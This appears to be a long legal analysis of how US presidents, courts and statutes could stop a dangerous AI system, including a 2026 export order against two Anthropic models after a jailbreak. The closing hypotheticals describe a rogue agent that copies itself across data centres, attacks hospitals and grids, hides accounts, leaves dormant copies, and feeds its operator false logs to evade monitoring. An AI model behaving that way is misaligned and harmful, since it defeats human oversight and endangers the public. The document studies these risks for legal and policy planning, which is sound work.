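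The courts may also be too slow. In Los Angeles the President called up the first troops on 7 June, California sued on the 9th, and Breyer ruled on the 12th. That is very fast for a court, but federal agents could wipe a set of servers in an afternoon. If the owner learned of the raid only afterward, it would be too late for a judge to stop it.

### What a court can do afterwards

An injunction is most useful against something that continues, such as the occupation of a building or a ban on running a model. It normally names the officials who carry out the president's order, which is why the steel companies sued Secretary Sawyer and not Truman.

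Damages are harder to obtain than they were when Captain Little and Lieutenant Colonel Mitchell had to pay for what they did under orders. The Supreme Court held in *Nixon v. Fitzgerald* (1982) that Presidents are immune from damages suits over official acts, even those at the "outer perimeter" of their responsibility. If a subordinate commits an ordinary legal wrong on the job, a 1988 statute usually makes the United States the defendant instead, and the government remains immune for many decisions that involve policy judgment.

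A victim might instead sue the officer personally for violating the Constitution, but since 1980 the Supreme Court has refused every request to allow such suits in new kinds of cases. Even where the Court allows them, the officer is protected unless he violated a clearly established right. No court has ruled on an emergency shutdown of an AI model, so an officer could easily argue that the law was unclear. The owner's best claim for money would usually be against the government, for taking property without compensation.

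Criminal law is an even weaker check on the President. In *Trump v. United States* (2024), which arose from charges that Donald Trump had conspired to overturn the 2020 election, the U.S. Supreme Court held that a former President has absolute immunity from prosecution for using powers that belong exclusively to him. For other official acts he has at least presumptive immunity, which prosecutors can overcome only by showing that the prosecution would pose no danger of intruding on the executive branch. He has no immunity for unofficial acts.

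Under Trump v. United States, a President who invented an emergency could be immune from prosecution. Chief Justice Roberts's opinion treated investigation and prosecution as powers that belong to the President alone, and held that Trump was immune even if the investigations he had requested were shams. A President who told the Attorney General to investigate an AI company on a false pretext would therefore have absolute immunity. If he ordered agents to seize the company's data centre, he would be using a power over private property that he at most shares with Congress, so his immunity would probably be only presumptive. But courts may not examine his motives when they decide whether an act was official, so evidence that he knew there was no danger would not make the seizure a private act.

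The ruling did not give immunity to those who carry out the President's orders, so a soldier or official can still commit a crime under the Posse Comitatus Act or the ordinary criminal law. But the President controls the Justice Department and can pardon federal offences before anyone brings charges. An official who had followed written advice from OLC would also say that he reasonably believed his conduct was lawful. A pardon doesn't cover state crimes, but *Neagle* protects a federal officer from state prosecution if he did only what was necessary and proper to do his federal duty.

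### What Congress can do

Congress finds it easier to give a President emergency power than to take it back. It once tried to avoid this problem with the legislative veto, which let one or both houses cancel an executive decision without the President's signature. The Supreme Court ended that practice in a case about Jagdish Chadha, a student from Kenya who had overstayed his visa. The immigration service had let him stay, but in 1975 the House of Representatives cancelled that decision by resolution, as a statute allowed.

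In *INS v. Chadha* (1983), Chief Justice Warren Burger held that the House could not overturn an executive decision by its own vote, because an action that changes people's legal rights is legislation and must pass both houses and go to the President. Justice Byron White objected in dissent that the ruling doomed nearly 200 other statutory provisions, and that Congress would now have to choose between writing impossibly detailed laws and handing over power without keeping control. His prediction fits emergency powers, which a simple majority in each house can grant if the President signs the bill. If he later vetoes a repeal, 34 senators can keep the power in force.

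Money is different because either house can block a new appropriation by refusing to pass it. This could end a long war, but it would do little to stop the seizure of a data centre, which costs almost nothing, so agencies could pay for it from their existing budgets. Congress would have to pass another bill to forbid spending it has already approved, and the President could veto that too. Members often put such a ban into a large spending bill that the President needs.

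Congress can also refuse to ratify what the President has done. A refusal doesn't stop him, but it matters in court. In *Dames & Moore*, the Supreme Court counted Congress's silence in President Reagan's favour, so members who disapprove of an emergency order have a reason to vote on it quickly, even if they expect a veto. If both houses passed a resolution against the order, the President's lawyers would find it very hard to claim that Congress had acquiesced.

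### How much should judges defer about an AI system?

The best argument for deference is still Story's. The President has intelligence agencies and people on duty all night, while judges usually know only what the two sides tell them several days later. Wrongly blocking the President may also do far more harm than wrongly deferring to him. If a judge wrongly lets the government shut down a model for a week, the owner loses money, which the government can repay. But no later ruling can reverse the spread of a model that copies itself onto other machines because a judge wrongly kept it running.

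But it is dangerous to let the person who gains power from an emergency be the only one who decides whether there is one. Hughes refused to treat the Texas governor's order "as conclusive proof of its own necessity", and in *Korematsu* the government withheld evidence that would have weakened its case. Vladeck (2004) complains that many writers assume most emergency power belongs to the President. The 1792 militia act is good evidence against that assumption, since it required notice from a judge even when people were violently resisting federal law.

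Information and speed matter most in the first hours of a crisis. After a week, the government has had time to collect its evidence and a judge to read it. The most sensible approach is for courts to defer heavily at the start and demand better proof as the emergency continues. Breyer's December ruling lends some support to this approach, though the Supreme Court has not adopted it.

The argument from information is also weaker for AI than for an invasion. Story assumed that the President knew more about the danger than anyone else, but the developer of a frontier model usually knows more about it than the government does. The developer holds the model weights, the safety tests and the logs of what the model did, and it knows how many copies it is running and whether its engineers can still switch them off. The government may know more about foreign spies or attacks on other networks, but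 much of its case could come from the company. A judge could question the company's engineers directly, so there would be less reason to accept the President's account of what they know.

The company would lose money in a shutdown and might play down the danger, while a rival could exaggerate it. The company's engineers might also be honestly wrong about why the model behaved as it did. In Texas the judges could ask whether anyone had used dynamite. With an AI model they might have only a worrying test result, and experts could disagree about whether the model would do the same thing outside the test. Almost any such result would probably give the President a plausible basis for acting under the Ninth Circuit's approach, but *Sterling* would require the government to show that the result pointed to a danger serious enough to justify what it did to the company.

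To deal with this, judges can appoint their own expert, hear evidence in private, and order the company to preserve its logs. They can also consider who is withholding the facts. If a company refused to show officials its logs during a crisis, it could hardly complain that the President assumed the worst. If the government had the logs and would not let a judge see them, its claim to know best would deserve much less weight.

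## Which statutes already let the government stop an AI system?

Several statutes let the government block some of what an AI company does, but none clearly lets it order the company to stop running a dangerous model inside the United States. The Commerce Department came close in June 2026, when it used export law to bar foreigners from two models made by Anthropic, the company behind the Claude chatbot. Anthropic then switched both off for everybody because it could not tell which users were foreign.

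A President's lawyers would look for a statute before arguing from Article II. Under Jackson's three categories, the President's position is strongest when a statute authorizes the shutdown and weakest when a statute deals with the subject but withholds the power. But Congress doesn't always mean to withhold a power when it leaves it out of a statute. It wrote the laws on electricity emergencies with shortages and attacks on the grid in mind, so a court could infer very little from its failure to mention AI in them. An express exemption would count against the President much more heavily.

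### Export controls and sanctions

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 (ECRA) lets the Commerce Department require a licence to export goods, software or technology that could threaten national security, even without a declared emergency. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) runs the licensing system under the Export Administration Regulations, which also treat some transfers within the United States as exports. For example, if a company in California gives controlled technology to a Chinese engineer in the same office, that counts as a "deemed export" to China.

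BIS can act quickly by sending a company an "is informed" letter, which requires the company to get a licence for a particular kind of transaction. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) explains that Commerce has used these letters fairly regularly to stop sales of chips and chip-making equipment to particular Chinese customers. Commerce doesn't publish the letters and can send them without first inviting public comment.

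*A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) argues that export law applies most clearly to model weights, because they are the technology itself. The Commerce Department could stop a company from sending the weights to a data centre abroad or giving its foreign engineers access to them. It could not use this power to stop the company from running the model at home for American customers. It would also struggle to control weights the developer had already published, since the regulations exempt software already in wide circulation.

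The International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA), which the Supreme Court read narrowly in the tariff case, sets a stricter condition for its use. The President must declare a national emergency over an "unusual and extraordinary threat" that comes wholly or substantially from abroad.

IEEPA would be most useful against a dangerous model on foreign servers. Since 2015 the Treasury has used it to freeze the assets of people abroad who carry out serious cyberattacks, and the President could similarly forbid Americans to sell computing power to a foreign company that kept the model running. The government would have much more trouble using the Act if an American company built the model and ran it in Virginia. It could point to the company's foreign investors or customers, because the Act covers property in which a foreigner has "any interest", but it would still have to explain how the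 threat came from abroad.

Congress also deliberately limited IEEPA through the Berman Amendment, which bars the President from using the Act to restrict trade in "informational materials". Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, a blog essay on the June order, suggests that a language model and its answers arguably qualify. A court might well accept that argument for a model that writes essays and reject it for one that is producing attack code. Either way, a President who relied on IEEPA would have to address the exemption.

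### Production, communications and electricity

The Defense Production Act lets the President make a company fill an order ahead of its other customers' orders, and allocate materials, services and facilities, when he decides this is necessary for the national defence. Congress has defined national defence broadly enough to include protecting critical infrastructure. In an AI emergency, he might use the Act to get engineers, chips or a defensive model for the government.

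The Defense Production Act is a poor tool for stopping a model, because Congress wrote it to get things made. The government might try allocating a data centre's chips to government work, so that the dangerous model could no longer run on them. But if it left the chips idle, a judge would see that the work was a pretext. The original Act did include a procedure for taking property, which Truman's lawyers found too cumbersome, but Congress let that part lapse in 1953. Most of the remaining powers expire unless Congress renews them, so the President's lawyers would have to check that they were in force before he used them.

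The Defense Production Act's power to demand information from industry may be more valuable in practice. In an October 2023 executive order, President Biden used it to require developers of the most powerful models to report on their training and safety tests. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but the power comes from the statute, so a President could use it again to ask a company what its model was doing.

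Section 706 of the Communications Act of 1934 looks more like a shutdown power. If the President proclaims a national emergency, he may close radio stations or let the government take them over. Congress extended the section to wires in January 1942, a few weeks after Pearl Harbor, but the President may close "any facility or station for wire communication" only if he proclaims "a state or threat of war involving the United States".

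Most internet traffic travels through cables, so the stricter condition would usually apply. A cable landing station or a network exchange fits the wording quite well. A data centre fits less well because it is mainly used for computing, though a government lawyer could argue that the equipment connecting it to the network is a communication facility. The threat of war would be harder to establish. A model that had escaped its developer's control might be extremely dangerous without bringing the country any closer to war, unless a foreign government was behind it.

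Section 202(c) of the Federal Power Act, one of the act's two emergency provisions, lets the Energy Secretary order power companies to generate or deliver electricity during a shortage or similar emergency. The Energy Department has mainly used this authority to keep electricity flowing. In May 2025, it ordered a Michigan coal plant to stay open just before it was due to close.

Section 215A of the Federal Power Act, added in 2015, lets the Energy Secretary order whatever measures he thinks necessary to protect or restore the grid once the President has identified a "grid security emergency" in writing. Such an emergency could be a cyberattack that is disrupting the grid or is about to. The Secretary can act without notice or a hearing, for 15 days at a time, and his orders can bind users of critical grid equipment as well as its owners. If an AI system were attacking the grid from a known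 data centre, he could plausibly order the local utility to disconnect the building. He could not use this power against a system that was emptying bank accounts but not threatening the grid.

### Warrants against software

Federal agents can also ask a judge for a warrant to search for and seize property used in a crime, and the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act makes it a crime to break into or damage other people's computers. Since 2016, the federal rules have let one judge authorise remote searches of damaged computers across the country if the computers are in five or more judicial districts.

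Agents have used warrants to remove software from machines whose owners had done nothing wrong. In 2021 hackers exploited flaws in Microsoft's email servers and left behind small programs that let them back in. Many owners failed to remove the programs, so a federal court in Texas let the FBI delete them remotely from hundreds of servers. Agents could ask for the same permission to delete copies of a model that had spread to other people's computers. In 2011 a court also let the government replace the servers controlling a network of computers infected with self-spreading software, so that it could send the software a command to stop.

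The main difficulty is finding a crime, because the offences in the Act generally require a person who acted knowingly or intentionally. If somebody used a model to attack a hospital, agents could easily describe the crime to a judge. If the model broke into the hospital's network on its own and its developer neither wanted nor expected this, agents would have to find a person who had committed an offence. They would have a better case if the developer kept running the model after learning of the break-in. American warrants also don't give agents authority over servers in other countries.

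Even so, a warrant is probably the government's best legal tool in the first hours of an attack. Agents can get one quickly and without finding a foreign connection, and the judge's approval would make the later lawsuits much easier to defend against.

### The order of 12 June

On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order on advanced AI and security. It asks companies to give the government up to 30 days to assess frontier models before releasing them (Cameron, 2026, *Trump's new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration's stance*). The review is voluntary (Williams, 2026, *Trump's new AI executive order*), so officials could ask a company to hold back a model but could not use the review to force it to.

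A week later, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the two share the same underlying model. Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public with strong safeguards against use in cyberattacks. It gave Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards, only to a small group of partners for defending computer systems. A person close to the company told Reuters that the government had helped test Fable 5 and had approved its release, according to the Miami Herald's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026).

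Researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, then found a jailbreak, a way around Fable's safeguards. They got the model to identify several software flaws, and in one case it wrote code showing how to exploit one. The government heard about their report. David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, said the administration asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and that Anthropic refused.

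At 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. It required the company to get a licence before exporting or transferring either model "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located", according to a Bloomberg report reprinted by News Times, *Lutnick's Letter to Anthropic Warned of Curbs on Top AI Models* (2026). The requirement covered everyone except American citizens, permanent residents and American organisations, so Anthropic's own foreign employees in the United States also lost access. Lutnick threatened "prompt criminal and civil penalties" if the company did not comply.

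The order took effect immediately, and Anthropic had no reliable way to check a user's nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone that night. Its other models stayed available.

Lutnick said he was concerned that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries might get hold of the models. Anthropic complained in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the letter gave no details of the danger and that officials had offered only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak. The company had reviewed what it believed was the underlying report and found that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could do the same things. It argued that developers could hardly release new models if the government recalled every one with this kind of weakness. Anthropic accepted that the government should be able to block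 unsafe models, but wanted a fair and transparent process set by statute.

Anthropic first said only that the model had identified minor flaws. On 30 June it added that the model had also written exploit code, but said that every model it tested, including its much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same code. Sacks called the jailbreak grave and spoke of a "cyber weapon". The government never published its evidence, so outsiders can't properly judge who was right. But more than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed a letter supporting Anthropic that weekend.

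### Is using a model the same as exporting it?

Rozenshtein thought the government had at least a plausible legal framework. He published his article three days after the order, before the letter's text was public, and correctly guessed that Commerce was relying on export law. He distinguished between a model's weights, its answers, and access to the running model. Fable's weights stayed on Anthropic's servers when customers used it, so a control on the weights alone would have affected few people besides Anthropic's foreign staff. He warned that it might lock out some of the researchers needed to fix the problem.

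He thought the government had a better argument based on the model's answers. The regulations define technology as information needed to develop or use controlled items, which include some tools for cyberattacks. An answer that told a foreign user how to build such a tool could therefore count as an export. But this argument would justify cutting off all foreign users only if Anthropic's safeguards couldn't keep dangerous answers from them, which was the fact in dispute.

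The Harvard Law Review essay was written with access to the letter's text and was much more sceptical. A deemed export requires a "release" of technology, and BIS explained in 2016 that a release has to reveal the technology to somebody. A person who uses Fable sends a question and gets an answer without seeing the weights, the source code or the model's design. BIS has treated cloud computing, where customers use software on someone else's machines, as a service outside the regulations. The essay also rejects the argument about answers, because Lutnick's letter restricted the models themselves and did not specify which answers, or which controlled items, were of concern.

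The government's best reply is that people can copy a model through distillation, by sending it a huge number of questions and training another model on the answers. Anthropic has accused foreign laboratories of copying its models this way. But the regulations exclude a program's object code from the deemed export rule, even though a skilled engineer can sometimes reconstruct the source code from it. The essay argues that access to a model likewise shouldn't count as a release just because someone might use it to copy the model. Distillation would also be a better reason to restrict mass querying than to stop one Canadian engineer from asking for help with a program.

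BIS's earlier statements make the government's position harder to defend. The law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) cites three advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014 in which BIS concluded that remote use of software is not an export unless the user also receives the technology or source code. Companies have relied on these opinions for years, and they were still on BIS's website in June. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend export controls to remote access. Mayer Brown takes the bill as a sign that BIS doesn't have this power yet. That is a reasonable reading, but a bill passed by only one house is weaker evidence than the 1947 vote on seizing industries, and some members may only have wanted to remove doubt.

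Lutnick's letter cited two legal grounds, and both had further problems. The first is a regulation that lets BIS require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence users in certain countries, including China and Russia. Lutnick used it to require a licence for every country, which Mayer Brown calls unprecedented. The second is a section of ECRA on interim controls for emerging technologies, which an export control expert told Reuters the Commerce Department had never used before. In the Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (2026), two Democratic and two Republican House members asked whether Commerce had gone through the public notice and interagency consultation that the section requires, and on what basis it could skip them.

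Rozenshtein's view is closer to the essay's than their conclusions suggest, since he also thought it "far from clear" that remote use is an export. The essay has the stronger argument on the text of the regulations. Anthropic could still have lost in court, because ECRA exempts most decisions under it from the ordinary law on challenging federal agencies. Anthropic would have had to show that Commerce had exceeded the statute or violated the Constitution, and judges often defer to the government on national security.

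Even a lawful export order would have been an odd way to deal with a dangerous model. Americans lost access only because Anthropic couldn't sort its users by nationality. A company that could might have kept the model running for most of its American customers, one of whom could have used the same jailbreak. If the model itself had been attacking other computers, a licence requirement might not have stopped its attacks inside the United States.

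### How the order ended

Anthropic negotiated instead of suing. Its technical staff met officials almost every day, and it trained a new filter that it says blocks the technique in Amazon's report more than 99 per cent of the time. On 26 June Lutnick wrote that "certain trusted partners" could have Mythos 5 again. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that Lutnick's letter listed the partners in an annex. The Washington Examiner's *US releases Anthropic’s Mythos model to companies and agencies after block* adds that he reserved the right to change the licence requirements again if circumstances changed.

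On 30 June, 18 days after the order, the department lifted the controls on both models, and Anthropic restored access the next day. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic set to restore Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026), Lutnick wrote that Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks in the models, report malicious activity to the government, and work with it on standards and releases for future models. Anthropic also promised to give officials earlier access to important new models, along with staff and computing power for testing.

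One Anthropic customer did sue the government. Legion LegalTech, an American company that makes software for lawyers, employed Canadian engineers who worked from Canada. Business Standard's *AI startup sues US over export curbs on Anthropic's advanced models* reports that Legion filed the suit in Washington on 23 June and said that losing Fable 5 threatened its survival. Legion argued that the order went beyond ECRA and IEEPA, and that the model counted as informational material. It dropped the case after the government lifted the order, according to Sawicki (2026), in *Legal Tech Co. Drops Suit After Anthropic Embargo Is Lifted*.

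No judge therefore decided whether the order was lawful, and a later administration could send another company the same letter. It might never have to defend the letter in court, because a developer that loses money every day its main product is offline, and needs the government's goodwill for its next release, may choose not to sue. Commerce also got commitments about future models that it might not have been able to demand under any statute. In the same month, OpenAI delayed the full launch of GPT-5.6 at the government's request, apparently without an order. CNA's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models* quotes OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, who favoured safety testing but disliked "the idea of the government picking the customers".

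### The Pentagon's supply chain label

With the June order, the administration used national security law against Anthropic for the second time in four months. The Defense Department, now also called the Department of War, began using Claude in March 2025 under a special policy. That September it insisted on using the model for all lawful purposes. According to Anthropic's court filing, as summarised in The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*, the company dropped every restriction except its bans on mass surveillance of Americans and on lethal autonomous warfare.

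In February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth threatened to use the Defense Production Act to make Anthropic supply its model Claude on the department's terms. He also threatened to label the company a supply chain risk. The threats were hard to reconcile, since the first implied that Claude was essential to the country's defence and the second that it was a danger. Hegseth chose the label, and on 4 March he sent Anthropic two notices under two procurement laws, which govern what the government and its contractors may buy.

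Anthropic challenged the notices in separate courts and got opposite results. On 27 August a federal judge in California struck down the designation under the first law, 10 U.S.C. 3252. *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’* (Kelley, 2026) reports that the judge saw no meaningful threat to national security and called the designation unlawful retaliation. Law360's *Anthropic Judge Rejects Trump's Nat'l Security 'Blank Check'* adds that the retaliation was for Anthropic's public criticism of the government's position in the contract talks.

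On 25 September the D.C. Circuit voted two to one to uphold the designation under the second law, 41 U.S.C. 4713. Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* (2026) explains that the first law is about an "adversary" who might compromise a military system, while the second covers "any person" who might sabotage or manipulate one. The majority thought Anthropic's training of Claude could limit military operations, even if the company could not change the model after delivering it. It found that the dispute was about a contract term, not Anthropic's views on AI safety.

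The majority also agreed that the department had skipped the notice procedure the law requires, but called the error harmless. Government lawyers would cite that ruling if someone challenged a rushed order against an AI company. Their opponents would answer that a company facing a sudden order has the greatest need for a chance to dispute the facts, particularly when another judge has found retaliation on the same record.

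Anthropic asked the D.C. Circuit on 13 October to rehear the case, and the government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court to rehear the case because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. For now, the California injunction blocks the broader designation, but the department can exclude Anthropic's products from its own contracts under the second law.

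Neither law would stop a dangerous model. A designation can badly hurt a company by driving away the government and its contractors as customers, but the company may keep running the model and selling it to everyone else.

### Voluntary promises since September

The administration has mostly gone back to asking for cooperation. On 29 September President Trump and the leaders of six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments on controls and audits for frontier models. The same day he signed an executive order directing federal agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?* (2026) points out that the order imposes no duties on private companies. The order does require the President's science adviser to draft a new legal definition, which would take effect only if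 Congress passed it.

In November, Trump told a summit of Pacific countries in China that AI needed watching but that the United States opposed any form of strict regulation, according to Excélsior's *Trump afirma que EU se opone a "cualquier forma de regulación estricta"* (2026).

On 3 December his officials met the companies to set dates for the accord. According to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), the companies agreed to hire outside auditors by the end of the year and to announce how they would keep their models from getting into computer systems in unexpected ways. A committee of each company's board is supposed to review the company's compliance by 31 January 2027. The accord gives the government no means of enforcing these dates. If a company missed them, officials who wanted to stop one of its models would have to rely on the same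 statutes they had in June.

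## What could the President do alone against a dangerous AI system?

The President could probably stop the machines causing the harm for a day or two, preferably with a judge's approval or statutory authority. He would have less power over the company that built the system, and he couldn't keep running that company once Congress was able to meet. All the conclusions here are legal analysis based on older cases and statutes, not court holdings.

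### A weekend emergency

Suppose an American company has built an AI agent, a model that carries out long tasks on computers without a person approving each step. On a Saturday morning, copies are running on rented servers in Virginia, Texas and a country overseas. They have broken into the networks of dozens of hospitals and several power companies. Hospitals are turning ambulances away, and parts of two cities have no electricity. The company wants to stop the copies but has lost control of its accounts. Congress can't vote before Monday.

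The operator of the Virginia data centre is willing to help, but the operator in Texas refuses because it can't tell which machines hold the copies and would have to cut off thousands of other customers.

*Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI*, a Brown University white paper of 28 October 2026 by Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, works through a similar case. A mid-sized firm adapts a licensed model for commercial cyber operations and runs it in leased space at a data centre. Over several weeks the agent gets into a few hundred organisations, including utilities and hospital systems, and starts extracting payments disguised as consulting fees. It also feeds the firm false logs, so the firm's monitoring shows nothing wrong. Colgan and colleagues chose a moderately dangerous system because officials might quickly disregard legal obstacles if civilisation were at stake.

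The white paper arranges the possible responses as a ladder of six steps, and gives reasons why each might fail:

1. The developer or the firm using the model detects the problem, unless the system hides what it is doing.
2. They or the cloud company disconnect it from networks and cancel its passwords, unless it has accounts that nobody knows about.
3. The developer shuts down the model, unless copies are running on machines it doesn't control.
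4. The data centre's operator shuts down the building, unless the operator is unwilling, unreachable or compromised.
5. The government makes network companies disconnect the building, unless it misses one of the routes in and out.
6. A utility or the government cuts off the electricity, unless backup power keeps the building running or the system has reached computers abroad.

Private companies can take the early steps without an order, so the President's powers matter only if the companies can't or won't act. The table shows the law relevant to seven actions he might take.

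| Action | Best inherent theory | Statutes | Right at stake | Verdict (analysis, not a holding) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disconnect federal systems | Control of the executive branch | Information security law helps | Hardly any | Lawful |
| Order the developer to shut down | Emergency power where Congress is silent | None fits; export law covers only transfers to foreigners | Due process | He may ask, but probably needs a court to compel |
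| Enter a data centre and switch machines off | Protective power | Warrant rules help; the Posse Comitatus Act hinders soldiers | Freedom from unreasonable searches | Lawful with consent or a warrant; probably lawful for a few hours without either |
| Cut electricity or network cables | Protective power | The Federal Power Act helps; the Communications Act hinders | Other customers' property and speech | Electricity probably lawful under the statute; cables doubtful |
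| Delete copies on private machines | Protective power | Warrant rules help | Privacy and property of the machines' owners | Lawful for the FBI with a warrant; doubtful for the military |
| Strike the foreign site | Power to repel sudden attacks | The War Powers Resolution requires a report | Few that a court would enforce | Defensible only as a last resort |
| Run the laboratory for months | Emergency seizure | The Defense Production Act gives no such power | Compensation for property | Unlawful |

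### Federal networks and orders to the company

The President barely needs a theory of inherent power to disconnect the government's own computers. He is in charge of the executive branch, and federal law already lets the Homeland Security Secretary order civilian agencies to take emergency steps to protect their networks, including systems that contractors run for them. He would have good reason to act early. DiMolfetta (2026), in *Federal systems increasingly likely to face accidental AI breach after Hugging Face*, reported warnings from former officials and security experts that old systems, contractors and the agencies' own use of AI could let an AI agent into government networks. But disconnecting federal computers would not help the private hospitals that are already in trouble.

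An order to the developer would add little in this case, because the company is already trying to stop the copies. It might matter if the company refused to hand over its logs or to switch off other copies it still controlled, but the President would then have no penalty to threaten. The Supreme Court decided in 1812 that federal courts can punish only what Congress has made a crime, and no statute makes it a crime to ignore a presidential order to switch off a model. Commerce Secretary Lutnick could threaten Anthropic with penalties in June 2026 only because export law provides for them. Without such a law, the President would have to ask a judge for an injunction, as Cleveland did during the Pullman strike. The President could probably get one quickly while the copies were interfering with the interstate electricity supply.

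The company might reply that Congress has considered a shutdown power and withheld it. ITPro's *Preparing for an AI 'kill switch'* reports that the Senate blocked an attempt to fast-track one such bill on 16 September 2026. Bureau of AI's *Emergency AI Powers Need Clear, Testable Triggers* lists three emergency proposals from California and Congress, none of which was law as of 23 November. But refusing to fast-track a bill is much weaker evidence of congressional opposition than the 1947 vote on seizing industries. A court would more likely decide that Congress had been silent. That would put the order in Jackson's zone of twilight, where the President could rely on the kind of emergency power that Justice Clark described in 1952.

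### Switching off the machines

The servers in Virginia are the easy case because the operator and the developer both agree to the shutdown. FBI agents can enter and help switch the servers off, though they would still need the operator's engineers. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) explains that companies can turn off individual servers, but that very capable systems run across many computers and have no single off switch.

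In Texas, agents should telephone a judge and ask for a warrant. A careful judge might refuse if the agents couldn't name a person who had committed a crime. If the judge refused or couldn't be reached in time, the government would rely on the emergency exception in *Michigan v. Tyler*, the burning building case, which would probably excuse the missing warrant while patients were in danger.

But an exception to the Fourth Amendment only removes an objection to shutting down a private computer. The President still needs the power to do it. The protective power would give him that if the copies were also attacking a veterans' hospital or the electricity supply of a military base. For private hospitals and utilities, he would have to rely on what the Supreme Court wrote in *Debs* about clearing obstructions to interstate commerce, although the government in that case already had a court order.

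A judge would probably accept agents entering the building, isolating the suspect machines and leaving within hours. Switching off the whole building is harder to defend, since thousands of innocent customers would lose their services, and some of them might be hospitals that keep patient records there. The Texas operator's statement that it can't identify the machines would help the government on Saturday, but much less by Wednesday, when engineers had had time to look. The President would also be wise to send civilian agents, because using soldiers would raise issues under the Posse Comitatus Act and add little unless somebody was defending the building.

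The President could also ask a state governor, such as the governor of Texas, to act. States have a general power to protect public safety, which the federal government lacks. The Cato Institute's *The Emergency Need to Limit Emergency Powers* points out that many state emergency laws cover any man-made event that threatens life or property, and allow the governor to commandeer private property once an emergency has been declared. Cato wants tighter limits on these powers because they are so broad. That breadth may make a governor's order to shut down the building running an AI system legally safer than a presidential order based on any theory of Article II.

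### Electricity and cables

Colgan and colleagues conclude that neither federal nor state officials could lawfully cut the power to a dangerous AI system fast enough. They list five ways in which an order might fail, including difficulty finding the system's location and uncertainty about who has authority. Backup power is an equally serious obstacle. In two recent events, data centres kept running on it after losing their connection to the grid. Agents might therefore have to enter the building to turn off the generators, and once inside they could switch off the servers instead.

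The white paper argues that the realistic way to force a shutdown is through the courts, with cutting power from the grid as a weak fallback. That is probably right in general but too pessimistic for this weekend's scenario. Because the copies are attacking power companies, the President could use the grid security provision of the Federal Power Act to have both buildings disconnected. If the copies were attacking only hospitals, that provision would not help, and the President would have only a weak claim to inherent power to give orders to a private utility.

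He would have more trouble with network cables. The government would have to reach every company that connects the building to the internet, and one missed connection would leave the system online. The Communications Act also requires a war or threat of war before a President may cut private communications, and he would have neither. Because Congress set that condition, ignoring it would put him in Jackson's weakest position, though his lawyers could argue that Congress wasn't thinking about AI when it wrote the law. An order to shut off a cable used by thousands of people would also raise First Amendment objections. He would do better to ask the network companies for help, and many would probably give it.

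How much the President cuts off also matters. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) sorts responses by severity. It recommends denying a hostile system its computers and networks in a serious incident, but shutting down critical infrastructure such as power only to prevent an existential disaster, because the shutdown itself could do catastrophic damage. On that scale, disconnecting two buildings is a fairly modest step. Blacking out northern Virginia to reach one of them would go much too far, and a court applying *Sterling* would probably agree.

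### Deleting copies from a distance

Suppose the system has also installed copies on several hundred office computers whose owners haven't noticed. The FBI could ask for a warrant to delete the copies remotely, as it did in the Microsoft case of 2021. The federal computer crime law exempts protective work by law enforcement and intelligence agencies only if it is lawfully authorised, so agents would still need the warrant or some other legal basis.

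The military might be faster, and its lawyers would argue that it was repelling an attack. Congress has told the Defense Department to prepare cyber operations for the country's defence and to carry them out when properly authorised, but that leaves open who may authorise one against a private computer in the United States, such as a dentist's. The Fourth Amendment limits searches and seizures by soldiers as well as police, and the Posse Comitatus Act would apply if the operation amounted to enforcing the law. OLC's theory about protecting federal functions would also need a very broad reading to cover a dentist's computer. Without a warrant, a military operation on private computers in the United States would probably be unlawful unless lives were in imminent danger and nobody else could do the job.

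A weekend might not be long enough, either. Gruetzemacher warns that a hostile system could leave dormant copies on scattered devices and start again once people relaxed. Finding every copy might take months of searching private computers, and by then the President could no longer claim that he had no time to ask a judge or Congress.

If the copies spread around the world, there might be no good option. In a study for the research institute RAND, Vermeer concluded that existing technical tools for stopping such a system were unlikely to work reliably. He thought action by one country at short notice would be risky and probably insufficient.

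### Bombing the site abroad

The sensible first step is to call the foreign government, which could send its own police to the building. If it agreed to let Americans act instead, most of the legal difficulty would disappear.

If it refused or didn't answer, OLC would have no trouble approving a missile strike. Protecting American hospitals is an important national interest, and striking one building on one night is well below what OLC calls a war. The strike would also be closer to what Madison and Gerry described than most of the operations OLC has approved since 1945, because the copies would already be doing harm inside the United States. This assumes that software can make an "attack", which is open to dispute.

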